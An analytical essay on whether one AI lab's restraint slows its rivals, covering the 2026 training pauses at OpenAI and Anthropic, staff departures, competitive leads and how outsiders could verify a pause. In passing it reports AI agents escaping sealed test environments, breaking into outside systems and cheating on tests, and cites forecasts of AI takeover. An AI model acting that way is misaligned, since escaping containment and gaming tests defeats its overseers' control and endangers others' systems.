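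A lab could give rivals a reason to slow down by making its own restraint conditional on theirs. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes sustain a safe pace if each keeps to it as long as the other does and threatens to race forever otherwise. Anthropic's offer in June to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same resembles the first half of this strategy. An unconditional pause doesn't create that incentive, because a rival benefits whether or not it joins in.

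Conditional promises can also weaken safeguards. Suppose two labs each promise to require strong safeguards unless the other releases a dangerous model without them. After such a release, the other lab may reasonably argue that its own model adds little to the danger. One careless release then lowers the standard at both labs. The same can happen when developers judge each open model against those already published.

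Critics doubt that a company will keep any promise that hurts its business. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's pacing proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. The February revision supports the claim that Anthropic can revise them at will. But Anthropic also postponed pretraining in November, giving up time it could have used to extend its lead, which somewhat weakens the claim that the proposals all benefit the company.

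### Who slowed after whom in 2026

The second half of 2026 is the best test so far of how frontier labs react to each other's restraint. If labs were imitating each other, one lab's slowdown should have followed another's, whereas if they were reacting to their own accidents, each slowdown should have followed an accident at the same lab.

| Date in 2026 | What the lab did | What had happened before |
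|---|---|---|
| July to August | OpenAI stopped risky runs and paused some reinforcement learning | OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| Mid-August | Anthropic said it didn't need a similar pause | OpenAI paused |
| By September 2 | Anthropic paused training it considered non-essential | Anthropic found that Claude models had reached outside systems |
| September 12 | OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic made the same promise |
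| September 25 | OpenAI halted training of its latest models | An OpenAI agent got out of a sealed environment |
| November 30 | Anthropic announced a delay to pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei |

Most of the slowdowns followed a lab's own accidents. OpenAI stopped twice after its models got out. Anthropic declined to follow OpenAI in August and slowed down only after finding similar problems in its own tests. The one clear case of a lab matching its rival is the evaluator promise, which concerned oversight rather than speed.

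The summer's incidents therefore explain the sequence better than imitation does. Both companies were giving more capable agents access to computers and networks, and both found that their test environments leaked. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the accidents raised the labs' estimates of the danger, which can move firms from racing to pacing without either copying the other. OpenAI's disclosure may also have led Anthropic to examine its own tests more closely. That would be learning from a rival's accident, which is useful but would not show that one lab's restraint leads others to hold back.

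Altman's statements fit this explanation. In July he told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. Axios reported that OpenAI had also helped shape the language of the employees' petition. When he endorsed Amodei's essay in September, he wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks" (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Altman already had the idea before he read Amodei's essay, though the essay may have encouraged him to speak up.

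Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". He added no promise like Altman's, so his agreement committed xAI to nothing. The subscribers who sued the companies that month see an unlawful agreement in the same exchange, but executives who had all watched the same accidents would probably agree publicly on a goal anyway.

Labs also shared other reasons to slow down. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down behind a safety car. It noted that the companies had no formal agreement, but that the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. A lab that expects a government review has less to gain by rushing. Employees were adding pressure too. According to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy,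 2026), Amodei's essay came days after an Anthropic employee resigned, accusing industry leaders of "gambling with our lives".

*AI巨头放缓先进模型开发“虚与实”* (杜, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese business newspaper, argues that the labs have a financial motive, since slowing frontier training saves a great deal of computing when each further gain costs more. Growth in Anthropic's annualized revenue fell from 56% in May to less than 20% by July, and in 杜's account, safety gave the company an appealing explanation for slower growth before its share sale. 杜 adds that a company looks weak if it slows down alone, but when three companies call for a slowdown together, it looks like the industry's choice.

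This may help explain the joint enthusiasm in September. It is less convincing as an explanation of the halts themselves, which began and ended with particular security failures. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic postponed pretraining after its shares went on sale, although a listed company still has reason to save money.

杜 expected Google and Meta to keep investing heavily, because their main businesses bring in plenty of cash, and noted that Chinese developers were raising money for new models. Neither Google nor Meta publicly announced a training pause like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis had supported Amodei's call in September, so a leader's approval is a poor guide to whether their lab will slow down. Meta, Mistral and Amazon all released new models between October and December, but these releases are weak evidence of how the companies reacted, because much of the work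 probably came before September.

The record partly supports the first premise. No lab is known to have stopped training simply because a rival had. But there is no public sign that a lab sped up to exploit a rival's pause, though outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

The second premise, that whoever overtakes a cautious lab will ignore danger, has weaker support, at least for the two leaders. If Anthropic slows down, OpenAI is one of the companies most likely to gain ground, and OpenAI halted much of its own frontier training twice in three months. Those halts make it hard to assume that OpenAI would ignore danger, although they don't show that it is the more careful lab, since better precautions might have prevented the accidents. The premise may be truer of competitors that have shown less willingness to stop.

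Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better test of whether competitors will copy a lab's restraint than anything that happened over the summer, because Amodei says no incident caused it. On the day he announced it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They argued that cautious labs need shared rules to avoid being left behind, and said OpenAI's September halt had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

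The proposal was probably not a reply to Amodei, since OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward the idea the week before. It was also not a matching delay, though early December, a few days later, was too soon to expect one. If a competitor postponed its next training run over the winter without having had an accident, that would be the clearest evidence yet that one lab's restraint can spread to another.

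## Whether restraint drives staff away

A lab that holds back may also lose the people who build its models. Researchers choose an employer partly for the work, and restraint can take away what they came for, such as a large training run, chips for experiments or the right to publish. If they join a competitor, they bring their knowledge of which ideas worked and which failed. The cautious lab then slows down more than it intended, and its competitor speeds up.

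Losing even one person can matter. Google paid more than $2 billion to hire Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, and part of his start-up's team. In June 2026 he left for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

Restraint may instead attract people who care about safety and give them a reason to stay, as Amodei says it has at Anthropic. Both effects could occur at the same lab. It might gain safety researchers while losing a few experts in pretraining, and the loss would not show in its total headcount.

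### Departures from Google DeepMind

The best evidence that restrictions drive researchers away comes from Google DeepMind's limits on publishing. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarizes the Financial Times' reporting, quotes an unnamed person calling such limits a "career killer" for a researcher. It also reports that the limits were the direct reason some people left, but doesn't give a number.

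DeepMind has become worse at attracting and keeping researchers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 of these researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two for each one who left.

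Zeki's founder says the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. However, the Financial Times reported those rules in April 2025, about halfway through the period, and figures for only the start and end of the period can't show when most of the decline happened. Of the people who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also keep commercial secrets. Researchers who cared most about publishing would more likely have gone to a university.

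Current and former staff gave Fortune other reasons for leaving, including large cash offers, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Fortune (2026) also found that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that employees were fighting management over defense contracts. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, many researchers resented their limited access to Google's chips, which the company was also selling to Anthropic.

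Some of these complaints suggest other ways restraint could drive staff away. A lab that slows down for safety may also fall behind, and one that caps research's share of compute will leave its researchers short of chips. Staff may be more patient if they agree with the reason, but we can't tell from DeepMind's experience, because its delays and shortages were not safety measures.

OpenAI had a similar problem when it moved resources from experimental research to ChatGPT. Several senior people left over the change, including a vice-president of research, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). The shift wasn't restraint either, but the departures suggest that researchers may leave when a lab cuts their project, whatever its motive. Anthropic took a similar risk when it moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, unless most of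 them welcomed the change.

### After the training pauses

As of early December 2026, no known press reports describe anyone leaving OpenAI or Anthropic because of the year's training pauses. OpenAI did lose its heads of safety and ethics, its chief futurist and two senior business executives within a week in August, while it was still holding back some training. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the company's changes mainly to strategy. The Anthropic employee who resigned publicly in September objected to the industry's recklessness.

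The lack of reported departures is only weak evidence that pauses don't drive staff away. OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks or less, hardly long enough to make someone change jobs. Anthropic announced its longer delay only on November 30. Researchers can also leave without saying why.

OpenAI's restrictions also did not stop it from recruiting. Around the beginning of August, The Information reported that Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines, was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that she was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Because staff change companies so often in ordinary times, a few resignations after a pause would not show that the pause had caused them.

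### Leaving a lab that holds back too little

Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei writes that they hoped to reduce the risk from the whole industry by building AI carefully. Their departure shows that people will leave a lab over how it handles safety, but it doesn't show that they prefer a slower lab, because they wanted to build frontier models. Their leaving also created one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, so a lab can lose knowledge to a rival by being too careless as well as by being too cautious.

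More safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized". Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, moved to Anthropic that May.

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March 2026 over its agreement with the Pentagon. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). OpenAI responded that she had managed hardware and operations in its robotics division and was not a researcher. Her departure therefore probably transferred little knowledge of how to train frontier models.

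Google signed its own Pentagon deal in April, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, one former employee describes sending a proposal to the lab's chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it before Google signed. The writer considered the contract's restrictions even weaker than OpenAI's and felt unable to stay "in good conscience".

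Max Schwarzer, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in his announcement that he was moving to Anthropic to return to hands-on reinforcement learning research and join people he trusted, as quoted in exchange4media's *OpenAI’s VP of Research Max Schwarzer joins Anthropic* (2026). He moved within days of the Pentagon agreement, so the timing of a departure can misleadingly suggest a protest.

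Public explanations probably overstate how often people leave on principle, because someone who resigns in protest wants others to know, while someone who leaves for more money or a faster-moving lab has little reason to announce it. The military resignations also concern whom a lab sells to, and a researcher who wants strict limits on military customers could still be unhappy if the lab postponed a training run.

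### What the retention figures measure

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. Zeki's figures compare hires with departures among technical staff.

| Company | Still employed after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
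| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

Anthropic comes first on both measures, which fits the idea that a reputation for caution helps a lab keep staff. But DeepMind almost matches it on retention and comes last on hires per departure. The figures cover different periods, and hires per departure depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 in a year. If one hires 200 and the other hires 1,500, their ratios are 2 and 15, although each lost 10% of its staff. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's technical workforce has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind.

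SignalFire's figures have other weaknesses. People may be slow to update their LinkedIn profiles, and the figure for Meta covers the whole company, not just its AI researchers. The data come from 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic had promised to pause under certain conditions but had not announced a training pause, so they can't show how its staff would react to one.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic. It considered some of this normal for a fashionable start-up competing with older companies. It said Anthropic's attractions included autonomy, intellectual debate, flexible work and Claude's popularity among developers, but did not mention caution about AI.

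### What a signature on the petition shows

The *Pacing the Frontier* petition offers more direct evidence of what staff think about slowing down. It appeared on July 28, 2026, with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, and asked the US government to back international work on technical and regulatory ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

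By that evening it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total reached 1,324 within a week. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate, based on slightly later counts and LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high because it is based on signers from all of Google but only DeepMind's headcount.

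Signing the petition carried little risk for most people. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Still, nearly a quarter of the early signers withheld their names, so some may have worried about the consequences.

The signatures show that some people who build the models are concerned about the pace. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, commented that it seemed prudent "to have the ability to slow down deliberately". Anthropic's delay interrupted pretraining four months later. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see without a "near-future negotiated slowdown". O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, explains why he signed in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* and says he believes all the signers he knows are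 sincere.

Staff who want a negotiated slowdown may not be willing to stay at a lab that slows down alone. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote in the petition's comments, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while competitors continued. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signers and told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

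Nobody who signed the petition promised to stay through a slowdown or accept lower pay. The people most likely to leave may also be among the large majority at every lab who had not signed, though many in that majority may not have seen the petition or may avoid signing petitions.

A harder test would ask people to give something up. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a proposal from May 2026, suggests first surveying staff about a conditional pledge. Each signer would agree to stop working on AI capabilities for some months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab agreed too. The pledge would reveal more than the petition about how much researchers would sacrifice for a slowdown, but not what they would do if only their own lab slowed down.

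### Pay, shares and non-compete terms

Pay can hide the effect of restraint on whether staff stay. A lab might lose cautious researchers to a richer competitor, or keep frustrated ones by paying them more. In 2025, Amodei said he would not match Meta's highest offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, yet employees were staying, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. This suggests that salary was not their only reason to stay, but their shares were also rising quickly in value.

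An Anthropic equity grant worth $1 million in September 2025 would have been worth about $5.3 million at the company's last private funding round, ignoring dilution from new shares. Technology companies usually hand over such grants in installments, so an employee who quits early loses the rest. A researcher who disliked Anthropic's policies could therefore have lost millions of dollars by leaving.

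Going public changes those incentives. Companies usually prevent employees from selling shares for several months after a listing. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay 11 days after its shares began trading. If it has such a rule, some employees may wait to leave until they can sell. A wave of departures in 2027 could therefore look like a reaction to the delay even if people left because they could finally sell their shares.

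Non-compete terms affect the timing too. DeepMind has required some departing staff to spend up to a year on paid leave before joining a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A researcher who resigned in April 2025 over the publication limits might not have started work at a rival until April 2026. The prospect of a year away from research may have kept others from leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce such terms, so any difference between their departure rates and DeepMind's would partly reflect employment law.

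A lab could separate these causes by comparing employees whose work a pause interrupts with colleagues who have similar pay, shares and contracts but whose work continues. Suppose 3% of each group left in the six months before a pause, and 8% of the first group and 5% of the second left in the six months after it. The second group's increase of two percentage points would reflect causes common to both groups, such as being able to sell shares. Subtracting it from the first group's increase of five points would leave three points as an estimate of the pause's effect.

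Researchers would also need to know each person's specialty, seniority and next employer, since losing a pretraining expert to a competitor hurts a lab more than losing one to a university. Confidential exit interviews could help explain the moves, and records of accepted and rejected job offers would show whether restraint attracted replacements. Even with all this, one pause might not be enough to answer the question, because in a group of 100 people a difference of three percentage points is only three resignations, which could easily be chance.

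## How much one lab's restraint changes the outcome

Even if a lab keeps its staff through a pause, the pause may gain the world little time. The delay it causes can range from zero to the full length of the pause, depending mainly on the lab's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the lab's current capability.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the leading lab would finish some dangerous kind of model on March 1, and its closest rival would finish one eight weeks later, on April 26. If the leader pauses for six weeks and the rival doesn't react, the leader still finishes first, on April 12, and the first such model is delayed by six weeks. If the leader pauses for 12 weeks, the rival finishes first, on April 26, and the delay is only eight weeks. When rivals don't react, the delay equals the leader's pause or its lead, whichever is shorter. A pause by the second-placed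 lab doesn't delay the first model, because the leader still finishes on March 1.

The last four weeks of the 12-week pause add no delay and leave the lab four weeks behind its rival. A lab that cares only about delay should therefore resume when its rival draws level, but it can't see exactly when that happens. If its lead is equally likely to be two weeks or 14, a six-week pause adds either two weeks of delay or six, an average of four. If the lab knew its lead was eight weeks, the average of the two, the same pause would add the full six.

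The second-placed lab's restraint is useful only if the leader also holds back. Suppose the second lab is eight weeks behind the leader and a third lab is 20 weeks behind. If only the leader pauses for 12 weeks, the second lab catches up after eight, so the delay is eight weeks. If both pause for 12 weeks, the delay is 12 weeks, so the second lab's restraint adds four.

### When rivals copy and leaders catch up

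This arithmetic assumes that both labs work at a steady speed. In the table, the leader has four weeks of work left and the rival has 12. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Delay from a 6-week pause | Delay from a 12-week pause |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both labs keep their usual speed | 6 weeks | 8 weeks |
| The rival works 25% faster | 5.6 weeks | 5.6 weeks |
| The rival falls to half speed once it has nothing left to copy | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
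| The leader works twice as fast after its pause | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |

In the third row, the rival takes eight weeks to match the leader's current position, then eight more to do the last four weeks' work without help. By then the leader has also finished, after its 12-week pause, so the world gains all 12 weeks.

William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, also argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a competitor may be close behind but unable to overtake if it got there largely by copying. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) apply this to China in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and the use of American models. If the American contribution is large,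 Chinese progress would slow when American progress did.

One lab's pause would remove only part of that contribution. Chinese developers could keep training on answers from the models the lab already sells, and on answers from another American lab's newer models. The effect should be much larger if all the leading American labs slowed down together.

After a pause, a lab may also make up lost time. It can't save unused chip time, but it can save money, install chips that arrive in the meantime, and keep collecting ideas. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than being a few months ahead in research. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its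 research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

On those figures, an American lab that let a Chinese rival catch up could rebuild an eight-week lead in about nine weeks. It could also match the rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety work or to serve customers. But the compute advantage is over Chinese labs, so it wouldn't help an American lab that had fallen behind another American one.

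If a lab speeds up after a pause to catch up, the pause hurts the company less but also delays its models less. Once the lab has caught up, any dangerous model it builds arrives almost as early as it would have without the pause. The pause then helps only if the lab used the time to make that model safer.

A slower pace can also prevent setbacks. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If six weeks of extra care prevent a four-week emergency halt, the lab finishes only two weeks later than it would have. The world gains two weeks instead of six, but it also avoids an accident.

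All of this assumes that rivals can't steal the leader's work. A government that stole a model's weights would immediately gain the leader's current capabilities, so Parrack considers the American lead unreliable until labs improve their security. A lab that spends a pause protecting its weights may therefore keep more of its lead than one that races ahead with weak security.

### How long the leads are

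Epoch AI put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 roughly four months apart, which fits Amodei's figure of a few months between the leading American companies. However, Epoch AI's comparison covers only hacking and is very uncertain.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from four months to 12, the upper end of Amodei's six-to-12-month estimate. In early 2025, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to 10 months older, as quoted in Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, puts American systems "at least several months ahead", and Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* gives a similar estimate. A Mozilla report in September put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight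 AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Two months later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls, problems with Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

The reported gap in test scores between Chinese and US models has narrowed, but it doesn't show how many months behind the Chinese models are. Bloomberg Intelligence found that they trailed by 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, reported a gap of about 3% by October. If the best models already score close to the maximum on a test, several months of progress may add only a point or two.

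Even an estimate in months can mislead, because it usually compares a rival's new model with an old one from the leader. If the rival has sped up since then, it may need much less time to close the gap. If the leader has sped up, as METR found Anthropic had, it made more progress in the last nine months than in the nine before, and the rival may need longer. Comparisons of public models also leave out whatever each lab is using internally.

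On these estimates, a pause by the leading American lab could delay the frontier by a few months at most if its rivals carried on. A joint pause by all the American labs could gain perhaps four to 12 months. Anthropic's paper argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening export controls and stopping distillation, which would in theory allow the extra year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. But American labs could safely use only part of that lead for a pause, because using all of it would let China catch up, which Anthropic wants to prevent.

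### "If we stop, someone worse will do it"

People at AI companies often defend dangerous work by saying that someone worse would do it otherwise. Saunders describes this reasoning as a series of claims: the work would be bad in isolation, but it improves the lab's chance of winning, the world is better off if that lab wins than if its rival does, and this benefit outweighs the harm. The argument fails if any of these claims is false.

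The argument that one lab's restraint is futile assumes that a rival would soon build the same thing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that thousands of start-ups, academic laboratories and open-source groups work on AI, so no pause could cover everyone. But few of them can train a frontier model, and the leads above suggest that the closest rival may need weeks or months to catch up. A lab can't prevent a capability forever by stopping, but it may still delay it.

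In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would never slow down. The training halts at OpenAI and Anthropic over the following few months show that he was too certain, though they don't show that the labs would accept a long joint pause.

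In September, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models "would develop all the same". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes him as concluding that he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". Liu is probably right that one engineer makes little difference, but his argument is less convincing for a whole lab. If one of the few leading labs stopped, the frontier would lose a large share of its researchers and chips.

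Liu also says he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, while Anthropic calls a Chinese lead one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. Each side sees the other as the "someone worse", so the argument can keep both racing even if both would prefer to go slower.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, offers some evidence that they are less careful. Its policy paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In tests by a US government center, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. The center's tests concern misuse, however, and a model that refuses malicious requests may still escape from a test environment. If Anthropic paused, OpenAI or Google would probably be the first to benefit. Saunders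 thinks some Western labs would be more responsible than others, but is unsure how large the difference is and thinks it could change.

Even if a worse rival gets ahead, it may not do much harm. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a Chinese lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model doesn't give a country better factories, more energy or stronger alliances. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he questions the assumption that the United States would still control it. The danger of a rival's lead depends on how quickly AI improves itself. If a lead of a few weeks could grow into a permanent one, even a short period in second place would be dangerous.

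A lab also has to compare the harm of a rival's victory with the harm of its own racing. Saunders wants a wide margin for error because the people making this comparison are often biased. He suggests that benefits only 1.1 times as large as the harms would not justify a serious risk to everyone else, but that benefits ten times as large might. Few labs could claim such a margin if their rival had similar safeguards.

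Finally, the argument leaves out options other than racing and stopping. A lab could slow down until its lead was nearly gone, move staff from capabilities to reliability, or push its government to negotiate. Saunders thinks a lab that races should write down in advance what would make it stop, such as a comfortable lead or a change in its rivals. He also thinks diplomacy is worth trying even if it will probably fail, because it takes few resources compared with racing.

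The argument is therefore a good reason not to expect one lab's decision to lead to a permanent ban. It is also a reasonable objection to a long pause that gives the lead to someone clearly more reckless. It is a poor objection to a pause shorter than the lab's lead, because no one overtakes the lab in that time.

### Pace, pause or negotiate

Amodei still believes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to doubt that AI can be built safely. He wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, with government help, so that none of them falls behind and the United States keeps its lead.

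Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is the replacement argument applied to countries. It weighs against a long American halt, but has little bearing on whether one American lab should pause for six weeks when its nearest rivals are also American. The benefits of AI matter for a delay of any length. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a delay that gives safety researchers more time could also delay treatments for other patients.

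Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland's group would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. They believe making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead.

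A deal may be hard to reach. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept terms that leave it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual slowdown. An American pause could make negotiation easier by narrowing the US lead, or harder by giving China what it wanted before it had promised anything. Lifland's plan depends on China seeing the pause as an invitation to negotiate rather than a chance to gain ground.

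Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models with human feedback, is even more worried about the near future. According to Mowshowitz's summary of an interview from November, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, a lab that keeps going to stay ahead of a rival may build something that neither of them can control.

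In *When AI builds itself*, its June statement on self-improving AI, Anthropic accepts that more time would probably be good but warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It says a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than a joint one, because it doesn't lead governments, companies and the public to decide anything together. The arithmetic supports this for a long pause. Anthropic also warns that a lone pause would change the front-runner, but that would happen only if the pause lasted longer than the lab's lead.

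These views differ mainly over how much time safety requires. If a year or two is enough, American companies acting together could get much of that time from their lead over China, especially if export controls lengthened that lead. If safety will take many years, only an international agreement could provide the time. One lab couldn't provide enough time alone in either case. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, so he doesn't accept competition with China as a reason to take no precautions.

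### What the extra time is worth

An eight-week delay is only about 8% to 15% of the extra year or two that Amodei wants, but it could still matter if little time is left. In his September essay, he worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet by hijacking computers. On that timeline, eight more weeks would give people 15% to 31% more time to prepare.

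Some preparations depend more on calendar time than on better AI. Labs have to replace insecure equipment, vet suppliers and hire security staff before they can protect their weights from a foreign government. Software makers have to fix the flaws that models find and persuade customers to install the updates. Legislators have to hold hearings and negotiate. Anthropic noted in June that the inspection systems behind past arms-control treaties took decades to build. More capable models may help with parts of this work, but they can't make a parliament vote sooner. The petition *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 lab employees have now signed, mentions security measures and stronger oversight among the reasons to gain time.

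Other work requires the newest models, because researchers can't study a failure until a model is capable of it. Amodei compares studying AI's risks on 2023 models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's agents can deceive, cheat on tests and attack computers, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies. Labs also have to test safeguards, such as misuse classifiers, on the model those safeguards are meant to control.

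The newest models can also do some of the research. In an experiment Anthropic published in April, AI agents worked on the problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

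If AI can do more safety research each year, a month gained later is worth more than a month gained now. This is a reason to save a lead until models are strong enough to be useful but not yet too dangerous to use. Lifland is skeptical, calling the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". Saving a lead is also risky, because a competitor may catch up first or the models may become dangerous sooner than expected. Someone who shares Christiano's forecast should therefore use the lead now.

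A lab can gain time by postponing its next training run, and its safety researchers can keep studying the best model it already has. They lose only access to the next model, which they would eventually need to study but may not be ready to handle yet.

A pause can also give the lab's own safety team more time than it gives the rest of the world. If a lab has a two-week lead and pauses for six weeks, legislators and software makers get only two more weeks before a rival builds the dangerous model, but the lab's safety team gets six more weeks before its own version exists. The team can use that time to prevent an accident at its own lab, and if it publishes what it learns, it may help prevent one at a rival that never paused.

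## How outsiders could verify restraint

A pause is more likely to influence rivals, officials and job candidates if they can tell that it is real. In the summer of 2026, they mostly had to rely on the companies' own statements. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks when it announced the pause around the start of September. OpenAI also announced its two-week pause only after the fact.

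An outsider has to establish that the work stopped and that the lab would otherwise have done it. They can use computer records to establish whether the work stopped. To show what the lab would have done, they need documents from before the decision, such as a training schedule or a chip reservation.

### What outsiders would have to observe

| Form of restraint | What an outsider would have to observe | Possible without the lab's help? |
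|---|---|---|
| Later release | Whether a finished model exists and is not on sale | Only that it is not on sale |
| Unpublished weights | Whether anyone can download the model | Yes |
| Withheld findings | What the lab knows but has not published | No |
| Excluded customers | Whether barred customers can still buy | Partly, with test accounts |
| Blocked capability | Whether the public model refuses or fails | Mostly, by testing it |
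| Postponed or paused training | Which jobs ran on the lab's chips, and when | No |
| Smaller share of compute for research | What all the chips were doing | No |
| Waiting period | Who used the new model inside the lab, and for what | No |

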